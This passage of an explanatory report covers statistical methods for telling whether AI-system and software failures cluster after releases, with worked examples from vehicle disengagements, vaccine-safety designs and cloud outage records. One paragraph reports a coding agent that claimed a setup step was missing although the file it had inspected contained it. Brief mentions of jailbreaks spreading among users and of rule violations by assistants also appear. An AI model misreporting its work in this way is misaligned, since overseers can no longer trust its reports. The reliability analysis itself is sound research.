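If exposure is constant and there is no trend, φ equals D. Otherwise, it measures the variation that remains after correcting for exposure and trend. Ordinary Poisson regression assumes φ is 1. Quasi-Poisson regression estimates φ from the data and multiplies every standard error by √φ, because clustered failures contain less information than the same number of independent ones.

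Pan and colleagues applied this to two years of monthly disengagement counts from California, with miles driven as the exposure.

| Company | Disengagements | Monthly trend, β | φ | Corrected standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 224 | −0.021 | 2.03 | 0.016 |
| Cruise | 154 | −0.072 | 1.09 | 0.012 |
| Pony AI | 43 | −0.146 | 2.99 | 0.042 |
| Zoox | 58 | +0.008 | 1.12 | 0.023 |

Waymo's disengagements per mile fell by an estimated 2% a month, which would compound to about 40% over two years. The ordinary Poisson standard error is 0.011, so the estimate is 1.9 standard errors from zero. If the true rate were flat, chance would produce a trend at least that steep, in either direction, about 6% of the time, which many people would call suggestive.

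The correction multiplies Waymo's standard error of 0.011 by √2.03, which raises it to 0.016. Waymo's estimate is now only 1.3 standard errors from zero, and chance would produce one as steep about 19% of the time. Its 224 disengagements carry about as much information as 110 independent ones. Pan and colleagues conclude that it is more honest to keep monitoring Waymo than to report progress. The improvements at Cruise and Pony AI are still statistically significant after the correction. Pony AI's is significant despite the highest φ of the four because its decline was so steep, at nearly 14% a month.

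Waymo's φ is unlikely to be a fluke. If all 24 months went into the fit, chance alone would produce a value of 2.03 or more in about three of every 1,000 records. The correction adjusts for the extra variation but doesn't explain it. The monthly totals don't show differences between individual cars, and without software versions, nobody can tell whether Waymo's bad months followed updates.

### When one failure raises the chance of the next

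Failures may also cluster because they cause one another. A self-exciting model, or Hawkes process, describes this directly. Its failure rate at time t is

λ(t) = ν + Σ g(t − t_i)

where ν is a background rate and the sum covers every earlier failure, at times t_i. As *A Review of Self-Exciting Spatio-Temporal Point Processes and Their Applications* (2017) explains, the triggering function g determines how much an earlier failure adds to the current rate. In most applications its effect fades with time.

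Suppose the background rate is one failure a day, and each failure immediately raises the rate by 0.25 failures an hour. This increase decays exponentially, with an average life of two hours. Just after a failure, the rate is about seven times the background rate. Each failure directly triggers an average of 0.5 more (0.25 × 2), which trigger another 0.25, and so on, so each background failure leads to an average of two failures, including itself. Over long counting periods, D approaches 1/(1 − 0.5)², or 4.

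An AI agent's failures could plausibly cluster in time, because an agent that writes down a wrong conclusion will read it again at the next step. *When Should a Human Take Back Control?* (Yan, Roze and colleagues, 2026) looked for this effect in 163 recorded sessions of coding agents working on five software projects. In one session, the agent tried to open a script at the wrong location. Three minutes later, it reported that a setup step was missing, although the file it had inspected contained that step.

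Yan and colleagues fitted a Hawkes model and a Poisson model to 85 of the sessions and tested both on the other 78. Both models allowed the error rate to vary with the project, the time since the session began and the type of AI model, but only the Hawkes model used the agent's earlier errors. The Hawkes model predicted the timing of the test errors better by 10.0 units of log-likelihood (90% interval 3.0 to 17.6). The observed timing was therefore about 23,000 times more likely under the Hawkes model across all the test errors, but only about 21% more likely per error.

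The test sessions contained only 52 errors, 23 of which followed an earlier error in the same session. Those 23 all came from eight sessions. An earlier split of the same data, with 20 test errors, gave a gain of 1.9 with a 95% interval that included zero. Yan and colleagues had explored the data before they chose the larger test set, and they describe the analysis as exploratory.

They found a similar result in 950 runs of a benchmark that gives agents conflicting goals. The runs had no timestamps, so the statistical model used counts of decisions instead of minutes. Of 270 decisions with a technical failure, such as calling a tool without a required argument, 111 came after an earlier failure in the same run. Including earlier failures again improved the predictions, even after allowing for the AI model and the scenario.

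The earlier errors did not necessarily cause the later ones. Some coding tasks are harder than others, and an agent on a hard task will make several errors even if none leads to another. The coding-agent models did not include a measure of task difficulty. The same problem affects any search for bursts after a release. A Hawkes model with a constant background rate would probably fit two or three of assistant B's bursts rather well, but the fit would wrongly imply that each violation provoked the next, when a faulty AI model produced them all. Letting the background rate depend on the version in use partly corrects this.

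Evidence that one error causes another is stronger when researchers create the first error themselves. Pan and colleagues describe a simulation in which researchers injected errors into the object-detection and localisation modules of a self-driving car. A model in which errors in one module could trigger errors in another fitted the data better than models that treated the modules as independent.

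Hawkes models also need precise event times. *A competing risks interpretation of Hawkes processes* (2020) warns that counting events over long periods can mask self-excitation. When a log has only hourly or daily counts, an analyst can use a discrete version of the model, such as the one *Estimation of Multivariate Discrete Hawkes Processes* (2023) applies to incident monitoring. This version can't show the order of failures within a period, so daily counts would be useless for detecting an effect that fades in two hours.

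### How many failures a test needs

Serious AI failures are often rare, and a small number of them can look clustered or unclustered almost regardless of whether failures really cluster. If six failures fall at random in a 30-day month, there is a 41% chance that at least two share a day. An operator who investigates every such coincidence will waste a lot of time looking for a shared cause that doesn't exist.

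It is just as easy to miss a real cluster. With ten gaps between incidents, the lower limit for the ratio of median to mean gap is about 0.25, so a service as uneven as Claude was in 2024, at 0.36, would not be flagged as clustered. A ratio like ChatGPT's 0.51 needs about 60 gaps to have even a 50% chance of being detected, which would take eight months of records at ChatGPT's average of one incident every four days.

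The coefficient of variation also can't exceed about √(n − 1) for n events, according to *Measuring and Modeling Bursty Human Phenomena*. Ten failures therefore can't give a coefficient above 3, or a burstiness parameter above 0.5, however tightly they bunch, whereas 1,000 failures could give a burstiness parameter of 0.94. For this reason alone, a young product will tend to look less bursty than an old one. *Measuring burstiness for finite event sequences* proposes a corrected parameter that avoids the problem.

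An operator with few serious failures can sometimes test whether more common events cluster, such as blocked tool calls or corrections by human reviewers. These events provide much more data, but they may cluster for different reasons than serious failures do. For example, a new reviewer who corrects everything would produce a burst of corrections even if the AI system hadn't changed.

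## Testing whether the clusters follow changes

Failures can cluster even when nobody has changed the system. A burst may come from a network outage or from a jailbreak spreading among users. To find out whether bursts follow changes, the analyst has to compare the timing of failures with the change log.

Before looking at when the failures happened, the analyst should write down which kinds of change count, when the risk window opens and how long it lasts. The opening isn't always obvious, because an update can take hours to reach every machine. *Gandalf* (Li, Cheng and colleagues, 2020) describes how Microsoft monitors updates to its Azure cloud service, where more than 20% of rollouts took over 1,000 minutes, or about 17 hours. The window could open when the first machine gets the update or when the last one does. For an AI system, it makes sense to open it when the first users get the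 change, because failures can start then.

The length of the window after a change should match how soon problems are likely to appear. Azure's system checks the first hour after an update, when most of Azure's catastrophic problems appear, and a 30-day period for slower faults. It detected one slow fault more than 32 hours after the rollout. These figures come from cloud software, and bad advice may take longer to notice than a crashed machine. Seven days is a reasonable default for an assistant, partly because it includes each day of the week once.

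### The rate ratio, with and without a surge in use

Suppose a company releases 12 new versions of its assistant in a year, at least a week apart. Seven-day windows cover 84 days, or 23% of the year. Of the year's 100 failures, 40 fall inside the windows and 60 fall in the other 281 days. If use is the same every day,

rate ratio = (40 / 84) ÷ (60 / 281) ≈ 2.2

Now suppose each release attracts attention, and use is 50% higher during the windows. Those 84 days then contain as much use as 126 ordinary days, so

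rate ratio = (40 / 126) ÷ (60 / 281) ≈ 1.5

At the failure rate outside the windows, 126 days' worth of use would have produced about 27 failures, so the releases could account for about 13 extra. If daily use were the same inside and outside the windows, they could account for 22. So even with a rate ratio of 2.2, 78 of the 100 failures would probably have happened without any releases.

The correction for use treats all conversations as alike. If the surge comes from new users who ask unfamiliar questions, they may raise the failure rate even if the new version has no effect. With an exposure series split by user group, the analyst can calculate the ratio for existing users alone.

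### Shuffling the change dates

If failures were independent and use were equal, 40 or more of the 100 failures would fall inside the windows by chance about one time in 9,000. With the surge in use, this would happen about 3% of the time. Both figures are too small if failures came in bursts. Suppose use is equal, but 30 of the 40 failures happened on a single day. Windows placed at random would include that day 23% of the time, and would then nearly always contain at least 40 failures, so the true chance of such a high ratio is about 22%.

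Shuffling the change dates allows for this. The analyst keeps every failure and each day's traffic on its original date, moves the 12 release dates to random places in the year, and recalculates the rate ratio. The p-value is the share of 10,000 shuffles that give a ratio at least as high as the real one. Each burst stays intact, so in each shuffle it falls either inside or outside the period after a release.

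The shuffled dates have to be dates on which a release could have happened. If the company releases only on Tuesdays, and traffic is heavier on weekdays, the analyst should shuffle among Tuesdays. The analyst could instead slide the whole release calendar forward by a random number of weeks, moving any dates that run past the end of the year to the beginning. This keeps the weekdays and the gaps between releases, but a 52-week record has only 52 such arrangements, so the p-value can't go below about 2%.

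A low p-value makes luck an unlikely explanation but doesn't rule out others. Campbell and Ross (1968) took this view in *The Connecticut Crackdown on Speeding*, a study of a policy that wasn't introduced at random. They thought researchers gave significance tests too much weight, but found them useful for checking whether differences as large as those observed would be common if the data had been assigned at random.

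### Comparing each deployment with itself

One company with 12 releases is a small sample. A supplier whose assistant runs at several hundred companies has more data, but its customers differ from one another. A bank that updates often may also get harder questions, and a simple comparison between frequent and infrequent updaters would then make the updates look responsible for failures that the harder questions caused. Drug-safety researchers handle this problem with the self-controlled case series, a design that *Relative incidence estimation from case series for vaccine safety evaluation* (1995) introduced.

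Whitaker, Farrington and colleagues (2005), in *The self-controlled case series method*, explain that the method was developed when UK researchers needed to know quickly whether the MMR vaccine against measles, mumps and rubella could cause meningitis. The researchers had hospital records of children with meningitis but no precise count of the population those children came from, so they studied only the children who had fallen ill and compared different periods in each child's life. The risk was higher 15 to 25 days after a vaccine containing one strain of mumps virus, and the UK changed the composition of its MMR vaccines.

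Whitaker and colleagues work through a small dataset from Oxford by hand. Ten children each had one diagnosis of viral meningitis in their second year of life. The risk window runs from day 15 to day 35 after vaccination, a total of 21 days. For the first child, the year divides into 107 days before the window, 21 days inside it, 54 days from its end to the age of about 18 months, and the remaining 183 days. This child's diagnosis came before the window. Given that it came at some point in the year, the probability that it came in those 107 days is

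107 / (107 + 21r + 54 + 183a)

where r is the rate ratio for the risk window, and a is the rate after 18 months divided by the rate before. The child's own underlying risk would multiply every term in the fraction, so it cancels out. So does the effect of anything else that stays the same all year, such as the child's sex or genes.

The next step is to multiply the ten children's probabilities together and find the values of r and a that make the product largest. They are about 12 and 0.23. The estimate also depends on allowing for age. Whitaker, Weldeselassie and Farrington (2026), in *Delayed Exposures and Pre‐Exposure Periods in Self‐Controlled Case Series Studies*, give a simpler formula for when age doesn't matter:

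rate ratio = (cases inside ÷ cases outside) × (days outside ÷ days inside)

Nine of the Oxford children had a risk window during the year, and five of their diagnoses fell inside it. The simple formula gives a ratio of 5/4 × 344/21, or about 20. Adjusting for age lowers it to 12, because both the risk windows and the diagnoses came mostly before 18 months.

For AI, each deployment takes the place of a child, and the calendar month can replace age. The analyst needs only the deployments that had at least one failure, not a count of the others. If use varies, the formula uses conversations instead of days. The design works best if customers updated on different dates. If they all switched models on 3 March, the analyst can't separate the effect of the switch from that of anything else that happened in early March.

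The design suits effects that fade. *Core Concepts*, a review of self-controlled designs (Bots, Brown and colleagues, 2025), notes that a permanent exposure such as vaccination is acceptable when the increase in risk is short-lived. But a new model's faults may last until someone replaces the model. They would then raise the failure rate both during and after the window, and the rate ratio would understate the harm.

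Events must also be rare or independent of one another, and assistant B's 60 violations from one bad model were neither. Whitaker and colleagues suggest counting only the first event in each episode. One vaccine study, for example, treated repeat hospital admissions for convulsions within 72 hours as a single episode. In a dataset on a bleeding disorder, one child had five admissions, and keeping only first admissions raised the main rate ratio from 5.95 to 7.19.

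### Looking back from each failure

The case-crossover design, which Maclure introduced in 1991, starts from the failure instead of the change. The analyst checks whether a change happened in the seven days before a failure, then checks an earlier seven-day period in the same deployment. If changes don't make failures more likely, they should appear equally often in both periods. Bots and colleagues describe a case-crossover study of an antibiotic and heart attacks that compared the 14 days before each heart attack with 100 earlier 14-day periods for the same patient.

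With one earlier period per failure, the arithmetic is easy. Suppose 100 deployments each had a failure. In 30 of them, a change occurred only in the week before the failure, and in 12 a change occurred only in the earlier week. The other 58 had changes in both weeks or neither, so they show nothing about timing. The odds ratio is 30/12, or 2.5. (When changes are frequent, this isn't the same quantity as the rate ratio, and the two can differ noticeably.)

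This calculation assumes that, apart from any link to failures, changes are equally likely in both weeks. *Optimising the case-crossover design for use in shared exposure settings* explains that if an exposure rises steadily, earlier comparison dates will always show less of it. Many AI companies release more often as they grow. If a company had a 20% chance of a change in any week in spring and 40% in autumn, comparing autumn failures with spring weeks would give an odds ratio of about 2.7 even if every change were harmless.

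Using comparison weeks closer to the failure reduces this bias. Researchers can also measure the trend by making the same comparison, on the same dates, in deployments that had no failure. They then divide the odds ratio from the deployments with failures by the odds ratio from those without. This correction doesn't work when a provider updates all its customers at once, because both groups then have identical change logs. Researchers can instead use comparison weeks on both sides of the failure, such as the other weeks in the same month. But weeks after the failure are a fair comparison only if the failure didn't affect the timing of later changes.

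### Before and after one large change

Some changes are permanent and affect everyone, such as a new model that replaces the old one for all users on one day. An interrupted time series suits these better. It estimates the trend before the change, extends it past the change, and measures how far the later counts depart from it. For failure counts, the model is

log(expected failures) = log(exposure) + β₀ + β₁T + β₂X + β₃(T − T₀)X

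where T is time, T₀ is the date of the change, and X is 0 before it and 1 afterwards. The underlying trend is β₁. The sudden jump at the change is β₂, and β₃ is the change in slope.

*Interrupted time series regression for the evaluation of public health interventions* (Lopez Bernal, Cummins and Gasparrini, 2016) originally omitted T₀ from the last term. In that version, β₂ is the size of the jump at the start of the record instead of at the change, which can be badly misleading. The 2020 corrigendum by Lopez Bernal and colleagues gives the right equation, but people who learned the method from the original article may still use the wrong one.

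Their example is Italy's ban on smoking in public places, which began in January 2005. They used 59 months of data on hospital admissions for acute coronary events, and assumed in advance that any effect would be an immediate drop. Admissions fell by about 11%. Adjusting for the seasons and for extra variation in the counts widened the 95% interval for the rate ratio from 0.86–0.93 to 0.84–0.95, which still excludes 1.

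Lopez Bernal and colleagues insist that analysts decide beforehand whether to test for a jump, a change in slope, a temporary rise or a delayed one. An analyst who tries them all and keeps the best fit will sometimes mistake random fluctuations for an effect. The design also assumes that the old trend would have continued without the change, and that nothing else affecting failures changed at the same time. AI operators often break both assumptions. With monthly releases and weekly counts, the analyst has only about four points on either side of each release, too few to establish a trend.

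A comparison group that didn't get the change helps separate its effects from those of other events on the same date. Reversing the change also helps, because a failure rate that rises with a new model and drops when the old one returns is harder to explain by coincidence.

### When a failure prompts the next change

Campbell and Ross use the example of Connecticut, where 324 people died on the roads in 1955, the most of any year that decade. Two days before Christmas, the governor announced that anyone convicted of speeding would lose their licence for 30 days. Deaths fell to 284 in 1956, and the governor credited the crackdown.

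But the bad year had probably led to the crackdown, and an unusually bad year tends to be followed by a less bad one whatever anyone does. Deaths fell by less than half as much as they had risen the year before. They also fell in four neighbouring states in 1956, and Rhode Island's rate fell by more than Connecticut's. The later years gave more support to the crackdown, since Connecticut's rate continued to fall through 1959 while Rhode Island's rose. Campbell and Ross concluded that the crackdown might have worked, but that the high rate before it made this much harder to infer.

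For AI systems, this is the most serious problem with all these comparisons, because one of the main reasons operators make changes is to repair failures. An operator who replaces the model after its worst month will usually see an improvement, even if the new model is no better. The failures before the replacement also raise the rate outside the risk window, so the rate ratio falls and the change looks safer than it was.

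An attempted repair in the middle of a burst has the opposite effect. Suppose a faulty data feed causes five failures a day for ten days. After three days, the operator releases a new prompt that makes no difference. Of the 50 failures, 35 fall in the seven days after the new prompt, so the prompt appears to have caused most of them.

Failures can also delay changes. Google's example policy halts most releases once a service has overspent its error budget. Whitaker and colleagues (2026) calculated how such delays affect the estimated rate ratio for a harmless exposure with a 10-day risk window and 100 days of observation. They assumed that any event in the ten days before a planned exposure postpones it. The estimate is correctly 1 if the postponed exposure still happens within the 100 days, but 1.125 if it is pushed past them, because those cases drop out of the comparison.

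The usual remedy is to exclude a short period before each exposure. In the same example, excluding ten days corrects the estimate when the delays are long but gives an estimate of 0.89 when they are short, so the exclusion can create a bias where none existed. Whitaker and colleagues recommend a longer observation period, which limits the bias whether the delays are long or short. Their calculations don't cover failures that bring a change forward, which are at least as likely with AI as failures that delay one.

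A useful check is to plot daily failures before and after a change. *Risk of thrombocytopenia and thromboembolism after covid-19 vaccination and SARS-CoV-2 positive testing* did this for covid-19 vaccines and found fewer hospital admissions in the 28 days before vaccination, a sign that illness had postponed some vaccinations. For AI, a dip in failures before changes would suggest that failures delay changes, and a peak would suggest that failures prompt them.

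If there is a peak, the analyst can use the change log's "reason" field to separate repairs from planned releases. The analyst can also ignore everything before the change and compare the first week after it with later weeks, although this can't detect a permanent increase. The case-crossover design also helps if all the comparison weeks come before the failure, because later repairs can't affect those weeks. It should use only the first failure in each burst, because otherwise a repair prompted by the first failure will appear as a change shortly before the second.

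Campbell and Ross preferred to study events like earthquakes, which clearly weren't caused by the earlier figures. The closest equivalent for AI may be a provider's announcement that it will retire an old model on a certain date, because customers then have to switch regardless of how many failures they've had.

### Scrutiny, simultaneous changes and daily releases

People watch more closely after a launch, so they may record more failures then even if the failure rate hasn't changed. Bots and colleagues warn of the same bias in vaccine studies, where doctors may be more likely to record an illness if it comes soon after an injection. Dividing failures by the number of conversations checked corrects for reviewers who read more, but not for a new monitoring tool that detects more. Campbell and Ross note that Prussia's recorded suicides jumped by 20% between 1882 and 1883, when the civil service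 took over record keeping from the local police. An operator who introduces a better monitor along with a new model can avoid this problem by also running the monitor on stored conversations from before the release.

Several changes may also happen at once. In 2020, Azure had more than 300 rollouts a day, and about 45% of its clusters of machines received several in one day. If a company sometimes changes only its model and sometimes only its prompt, a regression with a separate term for each can estimate both effects, even if some risk windows overlap. If it always changes the two together, no analysis of the dates can separate their effects.

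Grouping different kinds of changes together can hide a real effect. In Whitaker and colleagues' data on an oral polio vaccine and a bowel disorder, the rate ratio 14 to 27 days after any dose was 1.30, which chance could easily explain. With a separate term for each dose, the ratio was 0.86 after the first, 0.56 after the second and 2.09 after the third. But splitting changes up can also suggest an effect that may not exist. The third-dose result was statistically significant, but further studies didn't confirm it.

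The more combinations an analyst tries, the more often this will happen. Five window lengths for each of four kinds of change make 20 rate ratios. If the ratios were independent, there would be a 64% chance that at least one had a p-value below 5% by luck. The real chance is lower because the windows overlap, but it is still far above 5%. An analyst who didn't choose a window in advance can calculate all 20 ratios in every shuffle, take the smallest p-value from each shuffle, and check how often it is at least as small as the smallest one in the real data.

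Frequent releases also make clustering harder to test. If a company makes 50 releases a year at random times, seven-day windows cover about 62% of the year, so about 62% of its failures would fall within a week after a release even if releases caused none of them. With a release every day, the windows cover the whole year, leaving no failure rate outside them for comparison. The analyst can limit the test to larger changes, such as model swaps, or shorten the window. One-hour windows after daily releases cover only 4% of the time, but they would miss faults like the Azure one that took more than 32 hours to detect.

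### Concentrated after changes, or caused by them?

Failures can cluster after changes that didn't cause them. For example, a travel company might release a new version of its assistant just before every school holiday, when customers ask more complicated questions. Failures would rise after each release, but they would still rise every holiday if the company stopped releasing new versions.

Li and colleagues describe a case from Azure in which software containers failed after an operating-system update on more than 200 clusters. The containers had already been failing before the update because of firmware defects. Anyone who looked only at the period after the update could have stopped a harmless rollout.

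A change can also cause failures that don't cluster soon after it. A model that gives bad advice about tax returns may go live in June and cause most of its failures the following January. The rate ratio for a seven-day window after the launch could be below 1.

To decide when to put extra reviewers on duty, the operator only needs to know when failures are common, not what causes them. But releasing less often, or undoing a release, will reduce failures only if the changes cause them. The travel company, for example, could halve its releases and still have just as many failures at Easter.

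### Random assignment during a staged rollout

All the methods so far compare different times, when other things may also have changed. An operator can avoid most of this problem by running two versions at once and assigning users to them at random. Holidays, traffic surges and network outages then affect both groups, and earlier failures can't influence which users get the new version. Software engineers call this setup a canary test when one version is a candidate for release.

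Lindon and Malek (2020), in *Anytime-Valid Inference for Multinomial Count Data*, show how to analyse such a test from the failures alone. If the new version handles a share s of the traffic and its failure rate is r times the old version's, the probability that the next failure comes from the new version is

sr / (sr + 1 − s)

The overall failure rate doesn't appear in this formula, so it can rise and fall during the day without affecting the comparison. A new version that gets 5% of the traffic should produce 5% of the failures if it fails at the same rate as the old one, and about 34% if it fails at ten times that rate.

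Operators will want to check the results continuously, but an ordinary significance test gives too many false alarms if they repeat it every hour. Lindon and Malek's test avoids this. After each failure, the operator updates the odds against the two versions being equal, and stops when the odds reach 20 to 1. If the versions are equal, the chance of ever stopping is at most 5%, however often anyone checks.

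Suppose that before the test, every possible share of failures from the new version seems equally plausible. With 5% of the traffic on the new version, one failure there raises the odds from 1 to 10. If the next failure also comes from the new version, the odds rise to 133 and the test is over. If assistant B's operator had tried its new model on 5% of users, at about one violation a day, this would have taken about two days. (An operator who expects smaller differences would start from more cautious assumptions and need more failures.)

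In a case from a large streaming service, Lindon and Malek's method took less than a second to detect a bug that affected about 60% of devices. The service counted successful starts of films and programmes, which are far more common than safety violations. *Rapid Regression Detection in Software Deployments through Sequential Testing* (2022) describes a related method at Netflix that compares the whole distribution of a measurement, so an operator could use it for severity scores as well as counts.

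The comparison can still go wrong if the two groups get different treatment after assignment. Reviewers who know which conversations come from the new version may read them more carefully, so they should work without that information and sample both versions at the same rate. Faulty logging can also bias the comparison. Lindon and Malek cite an experiment that accidentally removed users from one group, with a probability that depended on their results. If an AI agent crashes before it writes to the log, its worst failures will be missing from the data. Checking whether 5% of the recorded users are on the new version can reveal this.

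A single rollout tests only one change. To learn whether failures generally follow changes, the operator has to combine the results of all its releases, including the ones that caused no trouble. Keeping some users on the old version for several weeks also helps, because it shows whether the difference between versions fades, which means the new version had a temporary problem, or lasts, which means the new version is worse.

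Small rollouts miss failures that depend on scale. Suppose a new AI travel agent makes three times as many calls to a booking system as the old one. If 5% of users get the new agent, total calls rise by only 10%, which the system can probably handle. If all users get it, calls triple and the system may collapse. If the small rollout did overload the system, bookings would fail for users of both agents, and comparing the two groups would show no difference.

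They also miss failures that arise when users or agents affect one another. A way around an assistant's rules will spread slowly if only one user in 20 has the version it works on. If agents on both versions edit the same customer records, a mistake by the new version can cause a failure in the old one, which makes the two look more alike. Campbell and Ross call such spillover diffusion, and suggest that Connecticut's crackdown may have slowed drivers in neighbouring states too. Assigning whole companies to each version, instead of individual users, keeps most of these effects within one group but leaves far fewer units to compare.

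Rare failures may not appear in a test at all. At 1,000 conversations a day, a week-long test has about a 7% chance of including a failure that occurs once in 100,000 conversations.

Some changes can't be split between users. A shop may be unable to offer different returns periods to different customers, and a hospital can't randomly assign people to be nurses or patients. The operator can still randomise the date of the change, for example by drawing it from the next ten working days. Recent failures then can't affect which of those days is chosen, and the analyst can shuffle each date among the same ten days, because any of them could have been drawn. Customers and reviewers will still know that something has changed, so randomising the date doesn't remove the effect of extra scrutiny.

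## What the records of software and AI services show

Few companies publish enough data to run these tests. Most of the evidence is outages sorted by cause, which can support the claim that changes cause many failures. It rarely shows that failures cluster after changes, because that also requires the dates of all changes, including harmless ones.

Changes can cause most of a company's outages without making those outages cluster in time. This happens most easily at companies that change things constantly. If a company releases something every hour, and bad releases cause 70% of its outages, the outages could still be spread evenly through the year.

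### Where the 70% figure comes from

Google's *Introduction*, the first chapter of its handbook on running online services, attributes roughly 70% of outages to "changes in a live system", but gives no dataset, period or definition of a change. Elsewhere, the chapter's examples of change include a new type of user traffic, so the figure may cover more than software releases.

Other estimates have no better support. *A site reliability engineer's guide to change management* gives 75% and introduces it only with "it's estimated". *Reading postmortems* quotes the computer scientist Jim Gray, who in 1985 attributed 42% of failures to operator actions, system configuration and maintenance.

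Google's *Results of Postmortem Analysis* lists the eight most common triggers of significant incidents from 2010 to 2017. It draws on thousands of postmortems, the reports that Google's engineers write after such incidents.

| Trigger | Share of outages |
|---|---|
| New software | 37% |
| New configuration | 31% |
| Change in user behaviour | 9% |
| Processing pipeline | 6% |
| Change by a service provider | 5% |
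| Performance decay | 5% |
| Capacity management | 5% |
| Hardware | 2% |

New software and new configuration add up to 68%, so the handbook's 70% may come from an earlier count of the same reports. Adding changes in user behaviour and changes by service providers brings the total to 82%. (The eight shares add up to exactly 100%, so Google may have left rarer triggers out of the calculation.)

Google also sorted the outages by root cause, with very different results. Software accounts for 41%, failures in the development process for 20%, complex system behaviour for 17%, deployment planning for 7% and network failure for 3%. A root cause is the underlying weakness, such as a bug, while a trigger is the event that set off the outage, such as the release that introduced the bug. Someone who saw just the root causes might conclude that deployments were behind only 7% of Google's outages.

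The trigger table is decent evidence that changes cause outages at Google, since engineers assigned the triggers after investigating. They may blame changes too often, because a recent change is one of the first things engineers look for. The table gives no dates, so it can't show whether the outages clustered in time.

### Two answers from one company

Allamaraju (2019), in *Incidents*, analyzed one employer's records in two ways and got quite different results. The first analysis was limited to whether a change had come before each of just over 100 critical incidents, and one had in over two-thirds of them. The second sorted several hundred incidents by trigger. Changes accounted for about a third of the impact on customers, and software deployments made up about half of that third.

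The first question is a very weak test because the company made a few thousand changes every working day, so nearly every incident must have followed some change. Allamaraju presumably counted only changes that looked relevant, but that relies heavily on judgement. The samples also covered different parts of the business, and the second result measures impact instead of the number of incidents.

Even the lower figure depends on what counts as a change. About a fifth of the impact came from configuration drift, where machines that should have the same settings gradually stop matching. In one case, a network switch had drifted from its partner and couldn't take over when the partner failed months later. Drift can begin with a manual change, but a failure that takes months to appear will fall outside any reasonable risk window.

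Over 40% of incidents ended by themselves while engineers were still investigating, but these accounted for less of the impact than drift did. Counting all the drift and all the unexplained incidents as change would raise the share of impact attributed to changes from about a third to about 70%. That would be the wrong way to count them, but the records are consistent with both figures.

Changes can also cause failures in combination. Google Cloud had a large outage on 12 June 2025, two weeks after it deployed the faulty code. According to Surfing Complexity's *Quick takes on the GCP public incident write-up*, Google had rolled the code out region by region, but the faulty part never ran during the rollout because it needed a policy change to trigger it. An analyst who logged only software releases, and linked failures to a release only if they occurred within seven days after it, would count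 this outage as unrelated to change.

None of these shares measures how risky a change is. Engineers measure that with the change failure rate, the share of changes that lead to a failure. DORA, a Google research programme on software delivery, uses it as one measure of stability. Allamaraju considered the rate at the company low despite the damage that changes did. If a company makes 3,000 changes a day and two of them cause incidents, its rate is one in 1,500, even if it has no other incidents.

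### Quiet weeks at Facebook

Facebook's records provide better evidence on timing. *Fail at Scale* (Maurer, 2015) plots the dates of events that breached the company's internal reliability goals and set off an alert. Far fewer occurred on Saturdays and Sundays, although traffic was steady all week. Over one six-month period, the only two weeks without incidents were the week of Christmas and the week when employees were supposed to write peer reviews.

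Maurer suggests that the site was more reliable when employees were too busy to change it. Traffic held steady, so lower use can't explain why there were fewer incidents at weekends. The drop probably doesn't just reflect fewer staff watching either, because the incidents had set off alerts. The weekday peaks that Chu and colleagues found at OpenAI and Anthropic are harder to interpret, since use of those services may also fall at weekends.

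The two quiet weeks are striking but not conclusive. If every pair of weeks out of 26 were equally likely to be the quiet ones, the chance of getting those two would be one in 325. But Maurer may well have noticed the quiet weeks first and then looked for an explanation, and a different event in those weeks, such as a public holiday or a company party, might have seemed to explain them equally well. The charts also aren't matched to a change log, so they link incidents to times when staff were making changes but don't show that incidents followed particular changes.

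Allamaraju mentions similar anecdotes, including a colleague's joke that systems were mostly stable during a Seattle snowstorm because most people couldn't get to work.

### Failures during upgrades

Peer-reviewed research has concentrated on a narrower kind of failure, the kind that happens only when a system is upgraded. In *Understanding and Detecting Software Upgrade Failures in Distributed Systems*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2021) studied 123 of these failures, reported by users and developers, in eight widely used systems for storing and processing data across many machines. They excluded bugs that would also appear in a fresh installation of the new version, as well as failures from configuration changes.

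About two-thirds of these failures happened because two versions couldn't work together. In one case, the old version of a program saved its state without an ID field. The new version assumed that every saved file had one, so the upgrade crashed every worker machine.

Upgrade failures were unusually severe but rare. Of the 123 upgrade failures, 67% affected all or most users, compared with 24% of failures in general in an earlier study. In a random sample of 198 failures from that earlier study, only seven (3.5%) were upgrade failures. Together, these figures suggest that upgrades account for about 10% of the failures that affect all or most users (3.5% × 67 ÷ 24). This estimate is rough because the two studies covered somewhat different systems.

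Zhang and colleagues also cite a study of 597 public reports of cloud outages, 16% of which involved hardware or software upgrades. These percentages mostly measure different things from Google's, so they don't necessarily conflict.

| Source | Sample | What counted as change | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, handbook | not given | changes in a live system | roughly 70% of outages |
| Google, postmortems | thousands | new software or configuration | 68% of outages |
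| Allamaraju, first sample | just over 100 incidents | any change beforehand | over two-thirds of incidents |
| Allamaraju, second sample | several hundred incidents | change as the trigger | about a third of impact |
| Study cited by Zhang and colleagues | 597 outages | hardware or software upgrades | 16% of outages |
| Zhang and colleagues, on the earlier study | 198 failures | failures possible only in an upgrade | 3.5% of failures |

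When a failure appears can depend on whether the fault is in the new version or in how it was installed. *Why Do Upgrades Fail and What Can We Do About It?* (2009), a study of business systems, found that the leading cause of upgrade failures was errors in the upgrade procedure, such as broken dependencies between programs. These failures should tend to appear during the upgrade or soon afterwards, while a bug in the new version may not cause a failure until someone uses the feature that contains it.

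### Failure rates in the weeks after a release

Many engineers believe that failures peak after each release and then decline. The software safety specialist Chris Hobbs describes this pattern in Electronic Design's *Stabilize Software Upgrades in Critical Systems* (2014), but acknowledges that the evidence for it is mostly anecdotal.

The decline has some support. Jalote and Murphy (2004), in *Reliability Growth in Software Products*, point out that the failure rate a user experiences tends to fall with time even if nobody fixes any bugs. Users learn to avoid the situations that cause failures, and they finish installing the drivers and other software the new product needs. Jalote and Murphy model this by multiplying the failure rate by a constant factor in each unit of time.

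This model measures time from when each customer installs the product, so the total number of failures in a given week depends on how quickly customers adopt it. Suppose a group of users would have 80 failures in their first week with a new version, 40 in the second, 20 in the third and 10 in the fourth. If they all upgrade at once, the total peaks at 80 in the first week. If a quarter of them upgrade each week, the weekly totals are 20, 30, 35 and 37.5, so the peak comes in the fourth week and is less than half as high. A hosted AI assistant that switches everyone to a new model on the same day should produce a sharper cluster of failures than software that people install when they like, provided its users adapt in the same way.

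Microsoft's Windows team counted crashes and freezes per machine per day for the first 15 days after installation, according to *Predicting the Reliability of Mass-Market Software in the Marketplace* (Xue, Li and colleagues, 2016). The team used a fixed period because reliability changes with time in use, so comparing new installations with old ones would have been misleading.

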